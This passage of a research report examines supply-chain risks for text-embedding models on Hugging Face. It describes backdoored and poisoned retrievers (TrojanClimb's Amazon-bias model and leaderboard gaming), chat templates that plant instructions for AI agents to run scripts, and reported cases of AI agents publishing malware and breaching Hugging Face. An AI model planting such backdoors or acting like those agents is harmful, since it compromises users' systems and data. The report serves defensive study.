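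Longpre and colleagues also use a stricter filter that counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They reason that better models usually appear within a year and that outdated scripts account for most downloads of old models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test new code.

This filter suits chatbots better than embedding models. A company that indexed its documents with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in 2022 has to keep using that model until it re-encodes the documents, so its downloads in 2026 may reflect a working search system. The filter would exclude all of those downloads. The unfiltered counts include them, but also include downloads by every script that fetches the model and never uses it.

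Some publishers also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular, according to AI World. An attacker could do the same, so a high download count on an unfamiliar model is weak evidence that other people have used it safely.

### Systems that the counter misses

Download counts can also understate a model's reach. A company might download a checkpoint once, store it on an internal server and copy it to thousands of machines. Software that already includes a model may not need to contact Hugging Face at all.

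Download counts leave out even more use on hosted services, where one stored copy can process text for thousands of customers. NVIDIA's *baai / bge-m3* page, for instance, offers BGE-M3 in the company's own catalogue. OpenRouter's *Text Embedding Models* page ranks models by the amount of text processed in a week, and the top three are Qwen3 Embedding 8B, OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Small and BGE-M3. The Qwen model has less than 1% of all-MiniLM-L6-v2's downloads, and OpenAI doesn't offer its model for download. Longpre and colleagues caution that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, so its ranking doesn't represent hosted use in general.

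Researchers may now be able to survey deployed systems directly. Search systems rarely reveal their embedding model, but *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) shows that an investigator can identify it by asking the system questions. If the system displays the passages it retrieves, the investigator runs the same questions through several candidate models and checks which one returns the same passages. If the system gives only a written answer, the investigator adds text to each question to make one candidate model retrieve passages on a chosen topic. The same text usually has no such effect on other models, so an answer about that topic indicates that the system uses that candidate.

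The test covered 53 retrievers, but the method was prepared for only 19 of them, so the correct result for the other 34 was "unknown". The method was right every time when given the full ranking, 94.3% of the time with three unordered passages, and 92.5% of the time with only the answer. It also worked on OpenWebUI, a popular program for running chatbots with document search.

The method could show how many public chatbots in a sample share an embedding model, at least among those that allow enough questions. It would not reliably reveal backdoors, because an altered copy that ranks passages like the original on ordinary questions could pass for it. An attacker could also use the method to find systems that run a compromised model.

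### How developers choose a model and a version

Download counts don't show whether developers check who published a model. Researchers could ask them directly in surveys or interviews, while documentation and download patterns provide only indirect evidence.

Documentation influences which model many newcomers choose. Sentence Transformers recommends two of its own models, all-mpnet-base-v2 for quality and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for speed, and both are among the four most downloaded. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, uses BAAI/bge-small-en in its example for BGE models. That model is not a default, but anyone who copies the example gets a predecessor of the version that leads the feature-extraction list.

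Some software loads copies of embedding models published by someone other than the original developer. One Hugging Face repository offers copies of at least eight well-known embedding models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, two BGE models and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, with gte-modernbert-base as the default. It credits the original developers, but programs that load these copies also depend on the repository's maintainer.

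The examples also don't specify a model version. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, and a program can request one exact revision. The Python code on Qwen's model card names only the account and the model, so it requests the latest revision. The card's command for running the model on a server specifies version 1.7.2 of the server software but no version of the model, so the weights it loads can change when the repository is updated.

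Developers seem to pin software versions. In the quarter to November 2026, version 5.1.2 of the sentence-transformers library accounted for 18.7% of installations, almost twice as many as the newer 6.1.0. Pinning the library does not protect the model, which is downloaded separately.

Even old models can change. In about May 2026, Hugging Face listed the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 repository as last updated in March 2025, but a later listing shows an update on 1 June. The update may have changed only the description or another harmless file. If it had changed the weights, programs that request the latest revision would have received the new ones automatically.

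Checking the publisher can be difficult too. Microsoft researchers developed the E5 models, but the official copies are under "intfloat", the personal account of developer Liang Wang. Someone looking for a company name might reject the official copies and trust one from an account with a more corporate name.

A model's presentation may also influence whether developers choose it. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 from Hugging Face and found that they differed most consistently in their documentation. A classifier trained on features such as description length and the number of code examples had an AUC of 0.861, which means it would rank the popular model higher in about 86% of random pairs of one popular and one unpopular model.

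The study shows that a polished model page is a poor safety check. An attacker can write long descriptions and code examples without improving the model. The study does not show that good documentation causes downloads, since publishers may write more about models that are already popular. A high rank on a public leaderboard can also attract users.

### Shared base encoders

Several leading embedding models were built from the same earlier models. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is based on a six-layer version of MiniLM, and paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 is based on a 12-layer version. Together, these two embedding models account for 44% of embedding downloads. The first E5 models started from MiniLM and BERT, BGE-M3 is a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B started from Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

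Two models that share a name did not necessarily inherit the same weights. The two MiniLM embedders, one for English and one for more than 50 languages, need different vocabularies, so they cannot have started from the same checkpoint. MiniLM models are also made by distillation, which often fails to pass on ordinary backdoors.

If someone altered BERT on Hugging Face today, existing copies of E5 would stay the same because their training finished years ago. The alteration could affect only systems that use BERT directly and models that people build from it later. There are still many of both, judging by the 95.3 million monthly downloads of BERT's most popular version. Among embedding models, only all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has more downloads.

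Counts across the whole hub show how widely developers build on each other's models, but the totals vary. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or over 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. The AI Wire reported that Hugging Face's count was 151,448 by August, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a derivative. None of these totals separates embedding models from chatbots.

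Longpre and colleagues credit a derivative's downloads to its base model in some of their analyses. This better measures how far a backdoor in the base model could spread, provided the backdoor survives later training. They also found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old.

*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) provides a dataset that lists each model's declared parent, its relation to that parent, and its downloads up to March 2025. Researchers could use it to trace just the embedding models, but they would miss undeclared parents.

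Creation dates in such data can also be misleading. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, explains that Hugging Face gave all its older models the same creation date. The earliest date in the Model Atlas data is 2 March 2022. The AI Wire reports that 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, but some of these are probably older.

### One popular model or many obscure ones

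If an intruder replaced the official weights of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for one day, programs would request the model about 8.5 million times that day. At the hub-wide average of 20 requests per user, that is roughly 400,000 users. Those who had pinned an earlier revision would not receive the replaced weights.

The others might not notice anything if the attacker kept the vectors of ordinary text almost unchanged, as Shen and colleagues did for POR, because their existing indexes would still work. A backdoor that changes only the vectors of triggered questions would take effect immediately, while DisarmRAG would work only after the system encoded the planted instruction with the new weights.

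Such an attack requires control of the official account, and many people could discover it. Thousands of computers hold earlier copies of the file, so anyone can compare them, and a sudden change to an old model's weights would itself be suspicious. Security companies also monitor popular models. Palo Alto Networks last scanned paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 on 28 January 2026, the date Hugging Face lists for the model's latest update. A scan for malicious code would not detect a backdoor in the weights, but an independent record of when a file changed would help investigators.

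A more popular model can have a lower security rating. Endor Labs gives all-mpnet-base-v2 four out of ten for security and multilingual-e5-small eight, although all-mpnet-base-v2 has more downloads.

An obscure derivative is much easier to poison, because the attacker can publish it themselves. There may be no earlier version to compare it with, and few people will examine it. But it is also downloaded far less. The most popular BGE-M3 derivative on Dai and colleagues' list had 85,492 downloads, about as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives in 15 minutes.

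An attacker with a particular target may not need more than that. A model for Spanish legal search would mostly attract people who work with Spanish law, and the attacker could choose triggers and target passages to suit them. The popularity of the original BGE-M3 is little reassurance to a law firm considering such a model, because the people who watch the original may never have looked at the derivative.

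## Simulated leaderboard submissions of poisoned embedding models

Developers may try a model from an unfamiliar publisher if it ranks well on a public leaderboard. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether a poisoned embedding model could rank that well. They altered a popular BGE model so that it favoured negative documents about a chosen brand, and calculated that it would have risen from 57th to 26th place on the main embedding leaderboard. They never submitted the model, and the rise depended on training it on the leaderboard's public test data.

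### How MTEB ranks embedding models

The leaderboard is part of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *MTEB* (2022) with 58 datasets for eight kinds of task, including retrieval, classification and clustering. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues report in *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) that it has since grown to cover more than 250 languages, with over 170 contributors.

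A common score for retrieval is nDCG@10, which rewards a model for placing relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. If a question has only one relevant passage and the model puts it in position *r*, the score is

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}\ \text{ if } r\le 10,\quad\text{otherwise } 0$$

For the museum question about Sundays, the score is 1 if the opening hours come first, 0.63 if they come second and 0.5 if they come third. A backdoor that changes results only for triggered questions does not affect this score unless the benchmark contains the trigger.

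By default, MTEB combines the results of all tasks with a Borda count. On each task, a model gets one point for every other model it beats. The final rank therefore doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. If many models perform almost equally well, a small improvement can move one of them past dozens of others.

Anyone can submit a model to the MTEB leaderboard if it is available for download or through an online service. According to MTEB's *Adding a Model*, the submitter fills in a standard description of the model, runs the evaluation on the public datasets and sends in the results as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect before the maintainers accept it. Accepted results appear on the leaderboard after a day. The description has fields for the training code and data, but the submitter can leave them empty.

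MTEB also runs an arena, in which users compare the results of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The models' names appear only after the vote. For retrieval, both models search the same fixed set of documents. Arenas often convert votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength *s* and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Voters in MTEB's arena write their own questions, so a publisher cannot train on those questions beforehand. But a publisher who can recognise their own model can vote for it every time it appears.

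### The four parts of the training objective

Suri and colleagues named their framework TrojanClimb. It adds up four losses, each with a weight *c* that sets its importance:

$$L=c_{\text{poison}}\,\ell_{\text{poison}}+c_{\text{util}}\,\ell_{\text{util}}+c_{\text{bench}}\,\ell_{\text{bench}}+c_{\text{deanon}}\,\ell_{\text{deanon}}$$

| Loss | What it encourages | When the attacker can leave it out |
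|---|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>poison</sub> | The hidden behaviour | When the publisher only wants a better rank |
| ℓ<sub>util</sub> | Good results in ordinary use | When other parts of the training preserve them |
| ℓ<sub>bench</sub> | Good results on the leaderboard's test data | When the test data are private or only votes count |
| ℓ<sub>deanon</sub> | Results that the attacker can tell apart from other models' | When there is no voting |

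The attacker can keep the model useful by including ordinary training examples, or by starting from a good model and limiting how much its weights change. Shen and colleagues used a frozen copy of BERT for a similar purpose, but to restrict the outputs instead of the weights.

An attacker can tune the benchmark loss to target a chosen rank instead of the best possible one, because an implausibly good result might prompt an inspection. This targeting would be imprecise for an embedding model, since MTEB scores the order of the retrieved passages, not the training loss, and a model's rank also depends on how other models score on each task.

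Some publishers train a model on a benchmark's test questions only to raise its leaderboard rank, without planting a backdoor. Proof of such training is therefore a good reason to distrust the model's rank, but only weak evidence of a backdoor.

### Two hidden preferences in a BGE model

Suri and colleagues started from bge-large-en-v1.5, which ranked 57th of 208 retrieval models in May 2025, and made two versions, each with a hidden preference. The first favoured relevant documents with a negative tone whenever a question mentioned Amazon, but was meant to treat questions about similar companies normally. The second favoured documents containing a chosen web address, whatever the question. This second preference has no trigger in the question, so it is closer to a permanent bias than to a backdoor.

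The researchers used the language model Gemma 3 to generate 750 poisoned examples for the brand and 2,000 for the web address, and kept a fifth of them for testing. The test collection held 150,000 documents from the BEIR benchmarks, the documents the attacker wanted to promote, and relevant documents without the promoted feature. An attack succeeded only if a promoted document ranked first.

| Hidden preference | Success, original model | Success, poisoned model | Rank, original model | Computed rank, poisoned model |
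|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative documents about Amazon | 18.2% | 97.7% | 57 | 26 |
| Documents with the chosen address | 18.5% | 93.5% | 57 | 34 |

The original model sometimes put one of these documents first too, so the poisoning added about 80 percentage points for the brand and 75 for the web address.

The collection included negative, neutral and positive documents relevant to questions about Amazon. The poisoned model only had to change their order, which should be easier than promoting an article about a cathedral for every question, and is also harder to notice. When asked how to become a driver for Amazon's delivery service, the original model returned a cheerful description, while the poisoned model returned a passage with much the same facts that called the process frustrating.

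An attacker might not need to plant any documents for this, since many collections already contain critical reviews or news articles. The experiment did not test that case directly, because Gemma generated the poisoned examples for both training and testing. The retriever may have partly learned to recognise how Gemma writes negative text, and it might do less well with criticism written by people.

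The researchers give an example of normal behavior on other companies, a question about Alibaba for which both models returned the same document. They report no success rate for such questions, so it is unclear how often the bias spread beyond Amazon.

The web-address preference affects results only if the address appears in the collection, so a company that tested the model on documents without the address would see no sign of the preference. Anyone who knew about the preference could add the address to their own pages to raise them in the results.

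### How much the computed ranks prove

Suri and colleagues ran MTEB themselves and worked out where each poisoned model would have ranked. They submitted none of them, to avoid putting a malicious model on a real leaderboard, so the experiment did not test whether MTEB's reviewers would have noticed anything wrong.

The paper also gives two different accounts of the climb up the leaderboard. In the main results, the model with the brand preference rises from 57th to 26th. In the appendix, a model with the same preference rises from 23rd to third during the first pass over the training data. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different set of tasks or competing models. The main results are safer to cite because their starting rank matches the one in the description of the experiment.

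Training on the test data makes the ranks a poor measure of quality, because a model can memorise which passages answer the benchmark's questions without getting better at answering new ones. For the embedding models, the researchers report success rates, ranks and recognition in the arena, but no clean performance on unseen questions, so users might have found the poisoned model worse than the original. Dai and colleagues provide better evidence that an altered retriever can stay useful, since editing Contriever for one question barely changed its results.

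The simulation also lacked a clean BGE model trained on the same test data. Such a model might have ranked well above 26th, which would mean that the hidden preference lowered the attacker's ranking by many places. The version that favoured a web address ranked eight places below the other, perhaps because a preference that applies to every question interferes more with normal search.

### Recognising one model among 14

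Suri and colleagues simulated the voting arena locally with 14 retrievers, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and multilingual E5. They trained the poisoned model to return slightly different passages than its competitors did for 1,000 harmless questions based on summaries of scientific papers. With either hidden preference, the rates of missing their model and of mistaking another model for it were both 0.0%.

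Embedding models are easy to recognise because they normally give the same question the same vector each time. The attacker can run a private copy and check whether its results match those on the screen. Chatbots are harder to recognise because their answers vary.

The researchers did not simulate the votes that would follow. Dishonest votes have less effect when more honest people use the arena. Suppose two equally good models have split 100 votes evenly, and an attacker adds 20 votes for one of them. That model now has 70 of 120 votes, or 58%, and its estimated strength is 1.4 times its competitor's. If the models had evenly split 10,000 votes, the same 20 would raise its share to only 50.1%.

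The recognisable behaviour could also lose the model honest votes. The attacker trains the model to avoid the passages that other models rank as most relevant and return the next-best ones instead. This limits the loss of quality, but voters who ask similar questions may still prefer a competitor's results.

### Private test data

Suri and colleagues recommend that leaderboards keep most of their test data secret. Under their proposal, maintainers would publish a small part to show developers what the tasks look like, use a second, hidden part to detect models trained on the published examples, and calculate the final scores on the rest. Trusted auditors could inspect the secret data.

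In October 2025, MTEB gained a benchmark that partly follows this approach. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) describes a retrieval benchmark with 20 open datasets and 13 private ones, covering fields such as law, finance, healthcare and programming. MTEB's maintainers run the private tests themselves. They have promised to test models on the private data only through public channels and not to publish any model trained on it. Some models did notably worse on the private datasets than on the open ones, which suggests their public scores were inflated.

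The announcement presents RTEB as a remedy for overfitting and does not mention poisoned models. Some of the private data may also be easy to find, because the descriptions name public sources for several datasets, including TAT-QA, a financial question-answering collection, and case law from France's Conseil d'État. A publisher could train on those sources without seeing the exact test questions.

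MTEB later weakened this protection. According to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*, the maintainers have temporarily removed the private-score column. The underlying code change also excludes private tasks from the ranking and makes the average on public tasks the headline score. While this change remains, a submitter can again improve an RTEB rank by training on public test data.

Restoring the private scores would make it harder for TrojanClimb to raise a model's rank, but it would not keep poisoned models off the leaderboard. The same researchers also poisoned StyleTTS-2, a text-to-speech model, so that it spoke in a sleepy voice whenever the text mentioned Amazon. The leaderboard they used does not disclose its reference recordings, so the researchers could not train on them. The poisoned model fell from 15th to 20th place, but the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time. An attacker who starts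 from a highly ranked model may therefore not need to raise its rank.

A backdoored model could even earn a higher rank without gaming the leaderboard. BadCSE's training greatly improved BERT's sentence embeddings while planting the backdoor, and that improvement would also have raised the model's score on a private test.

### Reproducible scores and declared training data

MTEB used to collect scores that publishers posted on their own model pages, but it now requires submissions to its results repository instead. Chung and colleagues describe the repository's contents as verified, but this mainly means that other people can inspect a submission and repeat the test. The submitter still runs the public part of the benchmark.

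The maintainers have enforced some of the rules by hand. In *Removing from MTEB*, Muennighoff told a publisher that its model had been temporarily removed from the leaderboard because nobody could reproduce the results without the weights. In *Model metadata missing*, kardosdrur asked for information about a model's training while checking the top 200 entries. *MVEB* (2026) reports that MTEB now also stores the full settings of each test run with the results.

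These rules make it harder to invent a score, but they would not have exposed TrojanClimb. Its poisoned models produce the scores the researchers calculated, so an independent test would have confirmed those scores.

MTEB results apply to a particular revision of a model. A publisher could earn a rank with clean weights and replace them afterwards. Users can avoid this by downloading the revision tested on MTEB, although that revision could also contain a backdoor.

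MTEB also estimates how much a model's training overlapped with the benchmark. Chung and colleagues define this "zero-shot score" as

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where *n*<sub>total</sub> is the number of datasets in the benchmark and *n*<sub>train</sub> is the number that the model was trained on. A model trained on two of 40 datasets gets 95%. The score treats all such training alike. Most developers use a dataset's official training examples, which resemble the test questions, while TrojanClimb used the test data.

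The score also relies on publishers to report their training data honestly. At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% and models whose training data were unknown. Users objected that this hid good models whose developers had been open about their data, so MTEB replaced the filter with a more detailed label. An attacker can still leave the training data undeclared. A low score would not necessarily stand out either, because the highest-ranked models on the older English benchmark had trained on some of its tasks.

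### Submitter checks, vote monitoring and user reports

Suri and colleagues also recommend checking who submits models and who votes. Leaderboards could require accounts, limit how often each person votes and look for questions that repeatedly produce votes for the same model. Chatbot Arena, a voting site for language models, already monitors questions this way. The Open LLM Leaderboard requires submitters to log in to Hugging Face, but new accounts are easy to create.

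MTEB's pull requests create a public record of each submission, which outsiders can question. This could help investigators after someone discovers a poisoned model, but it does less to prevent the submission, because an attacker with a new account and a plausible model can look much like an honest newcomer.

User reports work best for faults that many people encounter. Visitors to the Open LLM Leaderboard have flagged models trained on test data, and MTEB has listed a guide to reporting such contamination. A backdoor with a rare trigger may draw no complaints, because the few people affected would see only an occasional bad search result. On Hugging Face, a model's owner can also close a complaint, and visitors then see it only if they look through closed discussions. The researchers propose prominent security warnings on model pages instead.

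The most practical defence against an inflated rank is to test the model on one's own documents. Tom Aarsen, who helped create RTEB and maintains the Sentence Transformers library, recommended this in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025), but noted that not everyone has suitable data. Such a test would reveal a model that had only memorised the benchmark. However, it would catch the Amazon preference only if it included questions about Amazon and someone checked the tone of the results.

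### Whether a higher rank brings more downloads

TrojanClimb's threat depends on users noticing the model's rank and downloading it, and the experiment measured neither. As evidence that users would do this, Suri and colleagues cite two text-generation models, s1, which had more than 10,000 downloads in May 2025, and Dolphin, which had nearly 1.5 million despite having no institution behind it. These figures show that models can spread quickly, but the researchers do not compare downloads before and after a change in rank, so publicity, a useful feature or automated software could also explain the downloads.

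A model can be popular without a high current rank. The BGE model in the experiment ranked 57th among retrieval models in May 2025, yet it was among the ten most-downloaded embedding models in 2026.

This comparison does not rule out that rank influences new users. A model that ranked well when it was new may keep its users for years, because switching would require them to re-encode their documents. Developers can also filter MTEB's leaderboard by language or field, so a model ranked 26th overall may appear near the top of a filtered list.

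Researchers could use MTEB's changes to its own ranking to measure how rank affects downloads. When the maintainers excluded RTEB's private tasks, some models may have moved up or down although their weights and documentation stayed the same. If their downloads then moved in the same direction, compared with models whose rank did not change, that would be much stronger evidence than the popularity of s1 or Dolphin. Researchers would need download counts that exclude repeated automated requests.

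## Reports of malicious models found on public hubs

Security researchers regularly find malicious models on Hugging Face. In the cases they reported in 2026, the danger came from programs or hidden text instructions, and none involved a backdoor in the weights of an embedding model. However, the investigators were looking for harmful programs, not altered weights. Their reports show how attackers get people to load a model, and several of these methods would also work for a poisoned embedding model.

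### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five held malicious language models in the GGUF format, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

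All five attacks used the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the text a language model receives. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k, which had appended a Windows program to the end of each file. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignored the program and the model worked normally. The account first uploaded the files with harmless templates, then replaced them on 26 November with templates that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran that command, it extracted and started the program, which could steal browser passwords and record keystrokes.

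The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. From the outside, this looks like a backdoor with a trigger, but anyone who opens the template can read the trigger.

These methods don't carry over to embedding models. An embedding model normally encodes text without a chat template and outputs only a vector, so its output can't contain a command for a user or instructions for an agent. Someone could append a program to an embedding model's GGUF file, but something else would have to start it. Safetensors, another common weight format, rules out appended programs because its loader rejects a file unless the declared weights fill it exactly.

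The count of five models also covers only one kind of attack. Malspark looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so its scan would have missed a backdoor in the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the scan covered 572,184 templates.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, points out that the "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because Düzgün explains in the text that downloads are not a count of people. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November also lacked the command that starts the program. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen found an identical copy of one model file on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

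### Fake models that delivered programs

In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS imitated OpenAI's release of its Privacy Filter model. It copied OpenAI's model page almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script, which installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

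HiddenLayer, a security company, considers those numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatically created accounts. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, but the incident shows that an unknown publisher can fake enough popularity in a day to top a list that real users browse.

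A campaign that began in September 2026 imitated small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation by Pluto Security, which traced 31 repositories to seven accounts. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, with no neural network. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

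On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys from machines that loaded it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the case, drawing on a report by the security company JFrog. The agent ran the model on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, which posted the agent's own API key and database password to the hub. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

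The last row of the table shows how a backdoored embedding model would differ from these cases.

| Case | Harmful part | What the user has to do | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Program at the end of the file, plus a chat template | Run a command that the model displays | 1,946 |
| timdedid | Chat template | Let an AI agent run commands | 482 |
| Fake OpenAI model | Script next to the model | Run the script | About 244,000, mostly or entirely fake |
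| Fake Qwen2 models | Python code in the repository | Allow the model's custom code | More than 32,000 |
| The AI agent's models | Python code, and code inside weight files | Allow the custom code or load the files unsafely | Not reported |
| Backdoored embedding model | Values of the weights | Use the model normally | No reported case |

Some hub abuse has nothing to do with models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) counts 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small hosted web applications) that promoted fake game cheats. In *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, Satou (2026) describes an attacker who stored malware and stolen data on the hub. These cases raise the number of malicious repositories but don't change the risk of downloading a well-known checkpoint.

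### Lookalike names

The fake OpenAI model used an old tactic, impersonating a known organisation. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts whose names resembled or exactly matched those of known organisations. An attacker could impersonate the publisher of an embedding model in the same way, without needing to include a script. The page could offer a working model with altered weights, which the usual example code would load.

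The re-upload of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 18 monthly downloads, which shows that copying a name does not attract users by itself. Fake downloads and likes could make such a copy more visible. But many developers copy an embedding model's full name from documentation, which takes them to the official account unless someone has tampered with the documentation or taken over the account name.

### Abandoned account names

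A program usually requests a model by its account name and model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, report that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's name.

If the original owner deleted the account without transferring the model, programs that request the model fail until someone re-creates it. If the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new name, so programs keep working. An attacker who registers the old name breaks the redirect, and programs receive the attacker's model without interruption.

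Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both still offered models whose Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing remote-access code. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

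Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. In September 2025, they still considered the wider problem unsolved. They did not name the affected models, so it is unclear whether any were embedding models.

This method suits an embedding backdoor because the attacker could publish a subtly altered copy of the original model under the old name, and existing search indexes would keep working. Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision, since the attacker's new repository would not contain it and the download should fail. Keeping a copy on an internal server also works if the organisation made it before the attacker took over the name.

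### Stolen accounts and a breach of the hub

An intruder who controls a publisher's account can replace model weights under a name that people already trust. The closest reported case is a breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it, and reached internal databases and service credentials. The agent system carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes two entry points and how the agent moved between systems.

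Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. The breach still matters for embedding models because many systems depend on models published by a few accounts.

Attackers have already taken over popular software packages this way. The Next Web (2026) reports that a credential-stealing version of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, was available for 42 minutes. At the July 2026 rate, programs would request all-MiniLM-L6-v2 about 250,000 times in that period. Altered weights might stay online longer, because they would not contact an outside server or steal passwords, the kind of activity that exposes a hijacked package.

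### Custom code in embedding models

Some embedding models need Python code that the standard software does not include. The software can download this code from the hub but is meant to run it only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The fake Qwen2 models and the AI agent's models exploited this setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied the setting across five model hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* and called it a critical security concern.

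Several legitimate embedding models come with instructions to turn on `trust_remote_code`, the setting that permits custom code to run. In August 2026, the example code for Nomic AI's *nomic-embed-text-v1.5* still turned it on, although a notice from Nomic AI explains that the setting is unnecessary from version 5.5.0 of Transformers and 5.3.0 of Sentence Transformers. Anyone who copies the example permits custom code that a current installation may not need. The example code for Alibaba-NLP's *gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct* also turned the setting on as of June 2026.

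Some of Alibaba's GTE models load their code from a second repository. In the Hugging Face discussion *Disable trust_remote_code*, a user asks how to run gte-large-en-v1.5 on a company network that blocks this. The suggested solution is to copy the code into the model's own folder and edit the configuration file.

A derived model can still depend on the original model's code repository. The configuration of one third-party model on Hugging Face, made from gte-multilingual-base, still points to Alibaba's code repository. Whoever controls that repository could therefore run code on machines that load models from other publishers. Pinning the model's revision does not pin code stored in another repository, because Transformers has a separate setting for the code's revision.

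Custom code could also imitate a backdoor in the weights. A few lines of Python could, without training, replace the vector whenever a question contains a certain word. The search results would be the same as with BadCSE's targeted attack, but someone who read the code could find the trigger.

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026) reports a flaw in the Transformers library that let code in a model's configuration file run even when the user had refused custom code. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, lists versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x as affected. The flaw was in the library's standard loading command, which also loads many embedding models.

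### Why file scanners miss a backdoor in the weights

Hugging Face uses several scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the antivirus program ClamAV checks every file whenever a publisher changes a repository, but Cornelißen notes that the documentation limits this to files under 2 GB. Since October 2025, file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for known threats. Protect AI, whose scanner also runs on the hub, reports in *4M Models Scanned* that it has checked more than four million models.

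Model scanners mainly look for code that runs when a model is loaded, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes as a danger of Python's pickle format in particular. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that its scanner first finds models with such code, then analyses whether the code is malicious, because some harmless models also contain code. Safetensors is not on JFrog's list of supported file types, which makes sense for a scanner that looks for code, since the format stores weights without executable code.

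Scanners also sometimes miss malicious programs. Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag Malspark's five models. The JFrog and Protect AI scanners did not flag the Python code in the fake Qwen2 models, and Hugging Face did not warn about the AI agent's second model. A clean scan is therefore only moderate evidence that a model contains no malicious program.

The names, shapes and size of a weight file are no evidence of whether the weights contain a backdoor. The file lists the name and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A backdoored BERT model can match the original in all three respects but have, for example, a weight of 0.031 where the original has 0.029. Legitimate fine-tuning produces changes like that too. The backdoor comes from many weights combined rather than from any single one, and it appears only when the model processes a text containing the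 trigger.

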